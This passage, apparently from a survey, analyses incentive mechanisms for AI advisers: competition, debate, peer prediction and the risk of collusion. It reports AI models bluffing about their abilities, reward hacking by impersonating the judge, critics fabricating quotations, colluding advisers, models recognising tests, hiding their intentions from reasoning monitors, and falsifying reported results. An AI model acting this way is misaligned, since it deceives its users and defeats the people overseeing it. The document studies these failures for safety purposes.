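Suppose a user brings 100 tasks to a strategic agent that finds half of them easy. Compared with doing a task herself, she gains 0.25 by delegating an easy one and loses 0.45 by delegating a hard one. If the agent were honest, she would delegate only the 50 easy tasks and gain 12.5. At the rates from the first test, she instead delegates 49 easy tasks, gaining 12.3, and 28 hard ones, losing 12.6. This leaves her slightly worse off than if she had done every task herself.

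A user who knows how the agent behaves still can't recover the 12.5. A high report from this agent means a 59.6% chance of success, just below the 60% that would make it worth hiring, so she would do all the tasks herself and gain nothing. She would avoid the bad purchases but couldn't pick out the easy tasks, because the reports no longer identify them.

Arghal and colleagues make the same calculation over both rounds for all 100 combinations, including the possibility that the agent is honest. A user who believes every report loses 68% of the gain from honest delegation. Of that loss, 71% comes from information missing from the reports, which even a fully informed user couldn't recover. The remaining 29% comes from her credulity, and warnings and user education can address only that part.

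The 68% depends on several assumptions. The researchers measured only first-round behaviour and assumed that strategic agents always bluff in the second round, where about two-thirds of the loss occurs. They also assumed that less able agents bluff as often as a model told that it was able, although less able agents bluffed less when tested on some of the same cases. When every agent is strategic, the credulous user loses more than five times the potential gain if all the agents are less able, and 36% of the potential gain if all are able. She is better off without the agents unless at least 64% of them are able.

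The user is in a weak position partly because she pays the fee regardless of the result. Paying the 0.10 only for success wouldn't be enough, because a bluff on a hard task would still earn the agent 0.015 on average. If the agent also paid her 0.02 for each failure, it would lose an average of 0.002 by bluffing but still earn an average of 0.082 on an easy task. Even a strategic agent in its last round would then report honestly, as long as the user could tell whether the task had succeeded without relying on the agent's word.

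## Competition and debate between AI systems

A client who can't design rewards for one adviser may instead be able to consult two with opposite interests. If one gains when she buys the risky fund and the other gains when she buys the safe one, each has a reason to expose the other's exaggerations.

### Biases that cancel

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, work out when this rivalry serves a user as well as a perfectly aligned adviser would. Their condition is that some weighted combination of the advisers' payoffs comes close to reproducing hers. Write u(a, y) for her payoff from action *a* when the true situation is *y*, and U_i(a, y) for adviser *i*'s payoff. There must be weights w_i, none of them negative, and a constant *c* such that

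|Σ w_i U_i(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and situation. No single adviser has to share her aims. They give the example of medical AI systems that want patients to get good treatment but also favour their sponsors' drugs. If every drug company sponsors one, the favouritism cancels out in the average.

In the fund case, suppose each adviser gains 1 if the client gets the better fund and another 2 if she buys the fund it promotes.

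| What happens | Risky fund's adviser | Safe fund's adviser | Average | Client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys risky, which is better | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Buys risky, which is worse | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Buys safe, which is better | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Buys safe, which is worse | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Each adviser always wants its own fund sold, but their average payoff is always the client's plus 1, so ε is zero.

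As in the one-adviser case, each adviser commits to a rule that the client knows, and her prior for the risky fund is 0.3. If each were the only adviser, the risky fund's adviser would use the 3/7 rule, and the safe fund's adviser would say nothing because the client would buy that fund anyway.

| Advice | Risky fund's adviser | Safe fund's adviser | Client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both silent | 0.7 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
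| 3/7 rule, other adviser silent | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| At least one tells the whole truth | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.0 |

If both advisers are silent, the risky fund's adviser gains by telling the truth. If the risky fund's adviser uses the 3/7 rule, the safe fund's adviser gains by telling the truth. Once both are truthful, neither can change what the client learns, so this is an equilibrium.

The general proof uses the same reasoning. In equilibrium, no adviser gains by switching to the advice that a perfectly aligned adviser would give, so the weighted combination of their payoffs can't rise after such a switch, and the client's payoff can't rise by more than 2ε.

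This works only if the advisers respond to each other. In the second row of the table, each acts as if it were alone, and the client gains nothing from hearing both. Collina and colleagues construct a similar example with a prosecutor and a defence lawyer.

Their payoffs also have to depend on more than sales. If each gained only when its own fund sold, their payoffs would not depend on which fund was better. The closest combination would be off by 0.5, and the guarantee would fall to 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. Competition might still help, because Collina and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Ravindran and Cui that advisers with exactly opposed interests reveal everything under a technical condition. But that condition can hold only if the user has a different best action in every situation.

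### Three guarantees

Collina and colleagues prove three versions of the result, each for every equilibrium:

| What the user does | What else must hold | Her guaranteed payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Consults every adviser and responds perfectly | One aligned adviser could lead her to the best action | What that adviser would give her, minus 2ε |
| Reports her estimates honestly and chooses by quantal response | Her information and the advisers' are substitutes | The best possible payoff, minus 2ε and two further losses |
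| Tests every adviser, then uses only the best one | Nothing more | What an aligned adviser would give her, minus 2ε |

*Quantal response* is a model of imperfect choice in which people choose better options more often, but not always. The user picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(λ × its estimated payoff). With λ = 5 and estimates of 0.68 and 0.32, she chooses the fund with the higher estimate 86% of the time. She loses at most (log 2)/λ, or about 0.14, by choosing this way. She also loses from errors in her estimates, which shrink as the conversation gets longer. "Substitutes" means roughly that knowing the advisers' information makes her own less valuable.

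The quantal-response guarantee is very weak in practice. Even with ε at zero and the most favourable λ, it takes more than 10²² rounds of conversation before the formula guarantees the fund client more than the 0.7 she can get alone. One honest message would be enough in her case, but the proof has to cover much harder cases.

The last version is closest to how a company chooses an AI supplier. It requires the user to measure how well she would do with each adviser, and Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their users are idealised. The advisers must also find an equilibrium, which is computationally hard even in simpler games.

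### Are existing models varied enough?

For competition to work, suitable weights must exist, but nobody has to calculate them. Collina and colleagues tested whether such weights exist by looking for weighted combinations of language models' judgements that matched a person's.

GPT-4.1 mini with one prompt stood in for the human on 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset, and the same model with 100 rephrased prompts stood in for the advisers. The best combination of advisers had about 52% less squared error than the best single adviser. For MovieLens film ratings, where the target was real people's average rating, the error was about 75% lower. In the opinion polls, combinations of up to nine models also matched individual respondents better than any single model.

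These results support the idea that a varied group can match a person more closely than any of its members does. They don't establish that the theorems apply, because the theorems require the error to be small for *every* action and situation, and the experiments measured average error. A model's answer to a poll question is also weak evidence of what its developer gains when a user follows its advice.

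Collina and colleagues also simulated small markets with up to six advisers. The user never did worse than the theory predicted, and in most cases the user did significantly better with a second adviser.

### Personal and public advisers

Real providers serve many users who want different things. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) compares providers that can treat each user differently, for example through a chatbot with memory, with providers that must offer everyone the same model, such as a downloadable one.

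If the combination condition holds separately for each user, personalised competition gives every user nearly what an aligned provider could offer using the information that all providers share. If each provider offers the same model to everyone, the condition also allows equilibria in which providers reveal almost nothing. A provider may withhold a fact from everybody because it would lead some users to a choice the provider dislikes. The guarantee can be restored with some further assumptions and a stricter condition, under which some of the providers' payoffs are themselves combinations of users' payoffs. In tests on opinion polls, the errors in meeting this stricter condition were about 40% larger than those for the original condition.

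Each user in the theory leaves for whichever provider serves her best. Williams and colleagues' experiment, in which a chatbot learned to target susceptible users, seems to conflict with the theory, but those users rewarded the replies that harmed them. Competition for their approval might have made the targeting worse.

### Advisers who know different things

Competition also does less to limit manipulation when each adviser knows only about its own product, because its rivals don't know enough to correct its claims. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (Teja, Ghalme and Gujar, 2026) studies this case.

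Suppose two sellers each have a good product with probability 0.3, independently. A buyer gains 1 from a good product and loses 1 from a bad one. She buys whichever looks more likely to be good, as long as the probability is at least one half. If both sellers are honest, each makes a sale 25.5% of the time and the buyer's expected payoff is 0.51. But honesty is not an equilibrium, because if one seller switches to the 3/7 rule, it makes a sale 42% of the time. The buyer's expected payoff then falls to 0.30.

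Teja and colleagues prove that a buyer who commits to a purchasing policy in advance can make honesty an equilibrium and get the best payoff available to her. In this example, she could commit to buying only with conclusive evidence, but she would then have to refuse even a product that was 90% likely to be good.

### Debate

In *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue before a judge, who picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, and each system cares only about winning, whereas advisers in the market models care about what the user does. As Collina and colleagues summarize it, the hope is that honesty wins because "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

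Debate could let a judge assess an argument too long to check in full. Suppose a false conclusion rests on 1,000 steps. An honest critic who can tell whether the argument is sound up to any point can find the first bad step by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about ten exchanges. The judge then checks only that step. But a critic who knows only that the conclusion is wrong might have to guess, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking a particular bad step. A dishonest debater therefore has a reason to make arguments long and tangled.

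Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras analyse debate using complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. Their 2024 and 2025 papers, as Collina and colleagues describe them, examine which problems an honest debater with limited computing power can win before a judge who can consult human judgement only a limited number of times. One of these papers is *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Such results help only if people answer the judge's few questions correctly. That is plausible for a step in a calculation, but less so for whether someone should leave her job.

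Early experiments on debate had mixed results. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) recount in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that debate didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy in the first tests with human debaters. A 2023 study found that debate helped when the debaters were skilled people but not when they were GPT-4. Results in 2024 were better when the debaters had information that the judge lacked.

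Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model through debate. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class solved competition-style maths problems, and the same model in a second role criticised the solutions. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted on each solution eight times. The solver's reward was the share of those votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The researchers knew the right answers but didn't use them in this training.

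| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers. This gain of about two points is small, but the critic also kept accuracy close to its peak later in training, which matters more because a developer without the correct answers couldn't see when to stop. With the judge alone, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all its solutions contained comments impersonating the judge or a critic.

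### Scoring reports against each other

*Peer prediction* doesn't need a judge to decide who is right. It pays an agent according to how well its report predicts other agents' reports. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models with the score

log P(other's report | this report) − log P(other's report).

A third model, the *expert*, supplies the probabilities. A proper scoring rule rewards it for accurate predictions, so it doesn't need to know the answer to the original question.

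Suppose either fund is equally likely to be better, and two advisers each identify the better one 80% of the time, with independent errors. If both are honest, they agree 68% of the time. Agreement scores log(0.68/0.5) = 0.31 and disagreement scores log(0.32/0.5) = −0.45. An adviser whose partner is honest then expects:

| What it reports | Average score |
|---|---|
| Its real opinion | 0.07 |
| Always "risky" | −0.07 |
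| The opposite of its opinion | −0.21 |

In peer prediction, if everyone has the same prior, honest reporting is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher reward. Qiu and colleagues used peer-prediction scores to retrain an 8-billion-parameter model that malicious training had made less truthful. This recovered most of the lost truthfulness, even though the expert model had only 0.135 billion parameters. In their tests, models acting as ordinary judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was over a hundredfold.

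Bergemann and colleagues use peer scores to control actions as well as reports. In their example, two agents always want to buy, but the client wants them to buy only if the investment is good, which happens half the time. If it is good, both agents see a high signal. If it is bad, one of them, chosen at random, sees a low signal. An agent with a high signal therefore thinks the other has one too with probability 2/3, and an agent with a low signal is certain of it. Their scores are:

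| Report | Other reports high | Other reports low |
|---|---|---|
| High | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Low | 1 | −1 |

An agent with a high signal has an expected payoff of 5/9 if it is honest and 1/3 if it lies. With a low signal, it expects 1 if it is honest and 7/9 if it lies. Honesty is better by 2/9 in both cases. The mechanism also cancels each agent's gain from buying and forbids any action that doesn't fit the reports.

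More generally, Bergemann and colleagues prove that a designer can obtain any behaviour the agents are capable of if each type of agent has different beliefs about the others. But the designer has to know those beliefs and be able to offer unlimited rewards. The rewards needed depend on the inverse square of the difference in beliefs, so if two types' beliefs differ by 1 percentage point instead of 10, the rewards may have to be 100 times as large.

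### Rewards that depend on disagreement

Bergemann and colleagues also use one agent's action to correct another's. Suppose two agents each invest part of a client's savings. Both know the best share θ, but one wants to invest θ + 0.2 and the other θ − 0.2. The client knows that their biases are equal and opposite, but not how large they are. If each agent is penalized 4.5 times the squared difference between their investments, they invest θ + 0.02 and θ − 0.02. A larger penalty brings both investments as close to θ as the client wants.

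The method also works for biases that aren't equal and opposite, but it needs a more complicated reward. The client must also know exactly how one bias depends on the other, and a large bias in one direction must always go with a large bias in the opposite direction.

### If the agents collude

An equilibrium only rules out gains from deviating *alone*. Agents that can make a deal may do better together.

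In the fund example, truthful advice gives the two advisers the highest possible total, so no deal benefits both. If selling the risky fund is worth 5 to its adviser instead of 2, weights of 2/7 and 5/7 still reproduce the client's payoff, so the theorem still predicts truthful advice. But if the safe fund's adviser keeps quiet while the other uses the 3/7 rule, the risky fund's adviser gains 1.2 and the safe fund's adviser loses 0.9. Both therefore benefit if the risky fund's adviser pays the other 1, and the client's payoff returns to 0.7. A company that owned both advisers would have the same incentive without any payment.

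Peer scoring is also vulnerable to collusion. Bergemann and colleagues' two agents average 2/3 if they report honestly, but 7/9 if they agree always to report high. They then buy every time, and half of those purchases are bad. Either agent could earn 1 by breaking the agreement and reporting low, so the agreement is unstable between strangers. Two copies of the same model might keep to it more easily.

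In Qiu and colleagues' scheme, two advisers that always say "risky" would score 0.31 each if the expert still expected honest reports. Once the expert learned what they were doing, it would predict the word with certainty and their scores would fall to zero. Updating the expert therefore prevents this form of collusion, but it does not prevent both advisers from always reporting the opposite of what they believe. In the two-fund example, doing so gives them exactly the same scores as honesty, which is consistent with the theorem because it rules out only equilibria with higher scores than honesty.

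Collusion is harder in debate because the two rewards always add up to the same amount. Kenton and colleagues used the same model as critic and solver, but the critic wasn't lenient. It often conceded early in training but rarely did so later.

### If they share the same mistakes

Agents that learned from similar data can also fail together without any deal. Collina and colleagues show that if each adviser's payoffs equal the user's plus random error, a large enough group meets their condition. With two funds and a tolerance of 0.1, their formula requires 254 advisers for a 95% chance of meeting it. The result assumes that the advisers' errors are independent. If every adviser overvalues the risky fund, adding more advisers won't cancel the error.

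The disagreement penalty has no effect on two agents that both favor investing θ + 0.2. They never disagree, so they incur no penalty and both invest too much. In the equal-and-opposite scheme, the penalty reduces the difference between the agents' biases but does not change their average.

Under peer prediction, an adviser that corrects a mistake shared by all the others can lose score, because its answer predicts their reports less well. Qiu and colleagues address differences in outlook with a large and varied pool of participants and experts, so that advisers gain nothing by tailoring a lie to particular individuals. However, with two possible answers, moderate differences in beliefs and a tolerance of 0.01, their proof requires about 7,900 participants and as many experts. It also assumes that these are drawn independently from the same population, but models trained on much the same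 text are not independent draws.

A critic that shares the solver's blind spots will miss the same errors. Using a separate model as the critic may not fix this. In preliminary tests by Kenton and colleagues, outside critics that didn't learn during training did not improve on the judge alone.

### If the judge can be swayed

The critic in a debate has as much reason to mislead the judge as the solver does. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary experiments, critics without a word limit wrote longer and longer replies and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but left critics less room to explain subtle errors. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions made no difference, because it was rewarded for winning.

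When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solver and put its accusations in bold and capitals, and the judge often believed it. Allowing the solver a rebuttal brought accuracy almost back to its level with the normal judge, although the solver also started using capitals and accusations. Kenton and colleagues think an unrestrained critic will usually learn to exploit the judge. They report that a similar 2026 study by Wells and colleagues also found critics winning with spurious objections.

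Another of their experiments casts doubt on the idea that refuting a lie is easy. They rewarded the critic for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, whichever side that favoured. The critic could learn to recognise correct solutions when trained to do so, but it improved only slowly at persuading the judge, so the ability to recognise a correct solution was evidently not enough.

Peer prediction avoids this problem because nobody has to be convinced, which may be why it works better when the gap in ability is large. In a market, the user is the judge, so competition protects her only if she chooses advisers by how much they help her. In Sharma and colleagues' study, misled users gave above-average ratings. If users choose advisers the same way they rate them, an adviser that corrects them will lose customers to one that agrees with them.

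## Bounded people and learned agents

Most of these theorems don't describe people who choose whichever adviser agrees with them. The guarantees from reward schemes, scoring rules and competition all rest on roughly the same argument. The agent does whatever brings it the highest payoff, and the mechanism makes honesty and obedience bring the highest payoff, so the agent can't profit by manipulating the person it advises. A person who gets honest advice and reasons correctly then does at least as well as she would alone.

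The conclusion follows if five premises hold:

- The person reasons correctly.
- The agent makes its best response to the rewards.
- The rules are binding, and everyone knows them.
- The agent can influence the person only through the mechanism.
- The person's preferences stay fixed.

None of these assumptions is exactly true of a real client and a trained model, so the bound's usefulness depends on how much of it still holds when each one fails.

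### A client who makes mistakes

A client has no protection if she believes every recommendation. If the fund adviser always says "risky", the client is right 30% of the time, instead of the 70% she would manage alone. The result that advice can't hurt a rational person on average doesn't apply to her, because she doesn't allow for the adviser's motives.

*Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) shows that if a person's estimate after each message is within ε of the correct one, and payoffs run from 0 to 1, she loses at most 2ε by acting on her estimate. If the client overestimates the risky fund by a fixed amount *e* whenever she hears "risky", and the adviser knows this, the adviser has to bring the correct estimate only to 0.5 − *e*. It can then sell to a share 0.3/(0.5 − *e*) of such clients.

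| Overestimate | Clients who buy the risky fund | Clients who get the better fund |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 70% |
| 0.05 | 67% | 63% |
| 0.10 | 75% | 55% |
| 0.20 | 100% | 30% |

An error of 0.05 lowers her accuracy by about 7 percentage points, but an error of 0.20 leaves her as badly off as the client who believes everything. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, the adviser with a harmful hidden aim moved people's ratings 8 to 9 points out of 100 further than an ordinary chatbot did. The comparison is rough, because a rating isn't a probability and some of that movement may not have been a mistake.

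### A client who learns from results

A client who doesn't know how her adviser behaves may still learn from how its advice turns out. Computer scientists call a learning rule *no-regret* if, over many decisions, the learner does almost as well on average as she would have by making the best single choice every time. Many simple rules meet this modest standard, and in the fund case it protects the client surprisingly well.

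A no-regret client does at least as well in the long run as if she had always bought the safe fund, so she is right at least 70% of the time. Her accuracy and her share of risky purchases can't add up to more than 1.3, so she buys the risky fund at most 60% of the time. This is the same maximum as for a perfectly rational client who knows the adviser's rule, even though the no-regret client knows neither the rule nor the prior of 0.3. If her accuracy averages 0.05 less than it would if she always bought the safe fund, the maximum rises only to 65%.

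A good average can hide a long run of bad advice. Suppose that when she hears "risky" she makes whichever purchase has done better after that word so far. The adviser tells the truth for 100 decisions, says "risky" in 30 of them, and is right each time. It then says "risky" every time. Each purchase now reduces the risky fund's lead in her record by 0.4 on average, so she keeps buying it for about 75 more decisions. Over all 175 decisions she has bought the risky fund 60% of the time and been right 70% of the time, as the bound requires, but in the last 75 she was right only 30% of the time. If the early decisions involved $10 each and the later ones $1,000, she has lost a lot of money. She can prevent this by weighting her record by the sums at stake, because one bad $1,000 purchase would then outweigh all 30 good ones.

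With more than two options, a no-regret learner can do worse. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, study learners that nearly always pick the option with the best total so far, as several popular algorithms do. In their example, the learner has three options and a strategic opponent changes its behaviour halfway through. Each cell gives the learner's payoff per round, then the opponent's:

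| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | Just above 0, 0 | −1, −2 | 0, −2 |
| Second half | −1, 0 | 1, −2 | 0, 2 |

The learner settles on A in the first half. In the second half A soon looks bad and B becomes the best choice, but B's total is so poor after the first half that it takes the whole second half to recover. The learner therefore picks C, and the opponent earns 2 a round in the second half, which averages to 1 a round over the whole game. If the opponent had committed to a strategy in advance and the learner had responded perfectly, the opponent could have earned no more than 0.

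The learner ends up with about 0 and has no regret in the technical sense, since no single option would have done noticeably better over the whole game. Yet if it had chosen B whenever it chose C, it would have earned 1 a round for half the game. A *no-swap-regret* rule prevents this by ensuring that the learner couldn't have gained much by replacing every use of one option with another. Deng and colleagues prove that against such a learner the opponent can't do better in the long run than it could by committing to a strategy in advance. With only two options, ordinary no-regret learning already has this property.

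Lin and Chen extend the result to advice. Their adviser sees the facts, makes no commitment, knows how the client learns, and can change its behaviour from round to round. In the proof, they treat the adviser's message and the client's resulting choice as a single, more detailed message. A no-swap-regret client responds almost perfectly to these combined messages, so the adviser gains hardly more than a committed adviser could. They also give an example of persuasion in which a client who chooses the action with the best total payoff so far loses this protection.

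The protection can fail when the learner has private information, as Lin and Chen note from earlier work, and real clients know things about themselves that their advisers don't. It also develops slowly. Under the standard learning rules that Lin and Chen describe, halving the adviser's possible extra gain takes four times as many decisions. That may be fast enough for someone who accepts or rejects an assistant's suggestions all day, but few people choose a pension often enough to learn this way.

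Exploiting a learner can also be slow. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) considers an opponent that has to discover its best strategy by playing. In one family of games, the number of rounds this takes grows exponentially with the number of options if the learner chooses whichever option has the highest total payoff so far, but much more slowly against any no-swap-regret learner. An AI adviser with millions of similar clients might avoid this limit by applying what it learns from some of them to the rest.

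### An adviser that doesn't best-respond

Economists have mostly studied the mistakes of the less powerful party, such as a customer dealing with a firm. An AI adviser may make mistakes too, and its mistakes can defeat a mechanism even if the adviser isn't trying to.

A best-responder changes its behaviour as soon as it learns of a new penalty, but a trained model's behaviour comes from the rewards it received in training. If the bank doubles the penalty for bad sales without retraining the model or telling it about the change, the model will go on selling as before.

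An adviser may also learn the wrong goal from the right training rewards. Suppose that in every training case, the worse fund also had the higher fee. An adviser that avoids worse funds and one that avoids high fees would earn identical rewards. The difference would appear only when a client asks about a bad fund with a low fee, after training has ended and the penalty of 2 can no longer change what the adviser learned.

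A model may not have stable preferences. Bergemann and colleagues cite research in which GPT models' choices often passed standard tests of consistency and larger models were more consistent, but they note that measured preferences can depend on the prompt. The model in Arghal and colleagues' reputation game bluffed on nearly half the hard tasks even when bluffing couldn't get it hired.

The monitor scheme, in which a wrong report sets off orders for 180% or −80% of the client's savings, shows how much this can matter. Suppose the monitor correctly reported a bias of 0.3 in testing, but the adviser acts on a different bias because a client words her request differently. The table compares this scheme with a simple rule that the adviser may invest at most 70%:

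| Bias the adviser acts on | Client's loss with no control | With a cap of 70% | With rewards set for a bias of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.195 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.101 | 0.195 |

The reward scheme is perfect when the adviser behaves as expected, but when the adviser is *less* biased than expected, the client loses nearly 20 times as much as she would with no control. The cap is never perfect but does reasonably well in every row.

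Ordinary mistakes are also expensive. Suppose the adviser has the expected bias of 0.3 but sometimes orders 180% by accident. If the best share θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, each accident costs the client an average of

∫ (1.8 − θ)² dθ from 0 to 1 = (1.8³ − 0.8³)/3 ≈ 1.77.

The scheme reduces her loss by 0.09 compared with no control, so accidents in 0.09/1.77 ≈ 5.1% of orders cancel the benefit. Compared with the cap, it reduces her loss by 0.054, so a rate of 3.0% cancels the benefit. These figures assume that accidents are equally likely whatever the best share is. A better but still imperfect adviser might go wrong only when the best share is close to 0 or 1, where the extreme orders are almost as attractive as the right one. Each accident would then cause a loss of about 0.7, and the break-even rates would rise to about 13% and 8%. With shares limited to between 0 and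 70%, no single mistake can cause a loss of more than 1, compared with 3.24 for the worst extreme order.

This is a strong argument for simple mechanisms. The more precisely a scheme depends on the agent's payoffs, the worse it can perform when the agent doesn't have those payoffs. The monitor's information may also get worse with use. Bergemann and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that training a model against a monitor of its written reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions while it continues to misbehave. A monitor that learned the adviser's bias by reading its reasoning could then report the wrong number, even if it accurately reported what it found.

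Limits on computation also weaken the revelation principle's case for considering only truthful mechanisms. Conitzer and Sandholm showed in *Computational Criticisms of the Revelation Principle* (2004) that the best truthful mechanism can require the designer to solve an intractable problem. In their examples, a mechanism that doesn't make truthfulness the agent's best choice leaves that problem to the agent instead. The designer then does as well as under the best truthful mechanism if the agent can solve the problem, and strictly better if it can't. Relying on an AI system's inability to solve the problem would be risky, because a newer model may be able to.

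### What the adviser believes about the rules

Even an agent that chooses its best response perfectly is responding to the rules it thinks are in force. Selling the worse fund brings the adviser 1, and the bank takes away 2 if it checks the sale. If the adviser thinks the bank checks 30% of sales, it expects to gain 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.4 by cheating, and the bank needs a penalty above 3.3 to stop it. If the adviser can tell which conversations the bank will check, no penalty will stop it from cheating in the others, because it faces no risk there.

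Some models can probably tell, at least partly, when they are being tested. Bergemann and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found leading models distinguished test conversations from real ones well above chance. How well they do this depends on how realistic the tests are, so the bank could make its checks harder to detect by drawing its tests from real conversations and choosing at random which sales to check.

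The bank could also judge the adviser by its behaviour over a long period. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (Araldo, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) studies people who might mislead a government to get larger subsidies. For example, a traveller who would happily take the bus could pose as a committed driver to get a bigger reward for switching. Earlier models assumed that the government would accept whatever profile she claimed. In this model, the government infers her profile from her actual trips, so to mislead it, she has to drive even when she would rather take the bus. Araldo and colleagues prove an upper limit on her gain, which is lower when the profiles are harder to tell apart. Some uncertainty about people's profiles can therefore help the government, even though it makes the subsidies less accurate.

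The same reasoning somewhat supports probation for AI advisers. An adviser with a bias of 0.3 loses 0.09 on every decision in which it imitates an unbiased one. If full freedom after probation is worth 0.09 per decision, the deception benefits the adviser only if it expects more decisions after probation than during it. But this assumes that the adviser cares about the outcomes of decisions made during probation. If it recognises that the clients are simulated and places no value on their purchases, it can imitate an unbiased adviser without losing anything.

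### Feedback that the adviser can shape

A mechanism controls only the behaviour that someone thought to include in it. Bergemann and colleagues point out that a reward can respond only to what an evaluator can identify about the agent's action and the state of the world. The designer can get the best possible result by setting a reward for every combination of the two if the evaluator observes both exactly, but rewards are useless if the evaluator can observe neither. A bank that advises its clients by chatbot is somewhere in between, because it can record a purchase exactly but can only roughly measure how a sentence affected the client who read it.

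The bank could ask clients whether they felt manipulated. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that its adviser manipulates people, and that 95% of an honest adviser's clients would answer no. What the bank should conclude depends on how good a manipulative adviser would be at reassuring its clients:

| Manipulated clients who would say no | Probability of manipulation after one "no" | After 50 out of 50 say no |
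|---|---|---|
| 60% | 14% | Almost 0% |
| 95% | 20% | 20% |
| 99% | 21% | 66% |

Depending on the row, the same 50 answers could suggest that the adviser is honest, be uninformative, or make manipulation likely. The bank can't tell which row it is in from the answers, even by asking more clients, because they are equally consistent with an honest adviser and with a manipulative one that reassures people well. The survey can still catch clumsy manipulation, since a complaint rate far above 5% would show that something was wrong. But the bank can't use it to rule out manipulation unless it has some other way of knowing how persuasive the adviser is.

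Learning from results has the same weakness if the adviser reports the results. Suppose the adviser always says "risky" and the client always buys, so that 70 of every 100 purchases are bad. She will stop buying if most purchases look bad. The adviser can keep her buying indefinitely by falsely reporting just over 20 of the 70 bad purchases as good, even though her learning rule works perfectly on the results she sees.

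Where independent evidence exists, such as a fund's published return, it removes the circularity. A bank can also test an adviser on past years, whose results are already known, instead of waiting a year for the result of each sale.

### When her preferences change

If an adviser has changed what a client wants, even perfect records can't settle whether it has harmed her. For example, a client persuaded to value boldness can buy the risky fund every time and have no regret, in either the technical or the ordinary sense, although she is worse off by her old preferences. With a learning rule, the results are measured by the preferences she has when she looks at them, so the rule will keep her buying.

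One possible reply is to separate the client's instructions from the conversation. Before talking to the adviser, she could write down the largest share she is willing to put in the risky fund, and agree that any increase will take effect only if she still wants it after several weeks without contact. Nobody then has to decide which of her preferences are right. The political persuasion in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments had mostly faded when they contacted people again five to ten months later, which suggests that waiting could filter out much temporary influence. However, a few weeks might be too short, and a client who talks to the same assistant every day never has a period without contact. The delay also slows down people who have changed their minds for good reasons.

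### Narrower channels

A more drastic response is to limit what the adviser can say. It might be allowed only to enter a single forecast in a form, or to choose between "buy" and "don't buy", with no conversation. Then it couldn't flatter the client or invent a deadline.

Fewer possible messages also make it easier to learn from experience. With the learning rules that Lin and Chen describe, the client learns separately how to respond to each message, and the guaranteed bound on her average regret is proportional to the square root of the ratio of possible messages to decisions. With 200 possible messages instead of 2, she needs 100 times as many decisions for the same guarantee. In open conversation almost every message is new, so she may never see the same one often enough to learn how to respond to it.

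She could try to ignore everything except the final recommendation, which would bring her back to two messages. But this works only if the rest of the conversation has no effect on her, which is the assumption in doubt. Removing the conversation is safer for the bank than relying on her to disregard it.

But a narrow channel also blocks rational persuasion. A client who receives only the word "buy" can't examine the adviser's reasons, ask about the fee, or mention that she will need the money next year.
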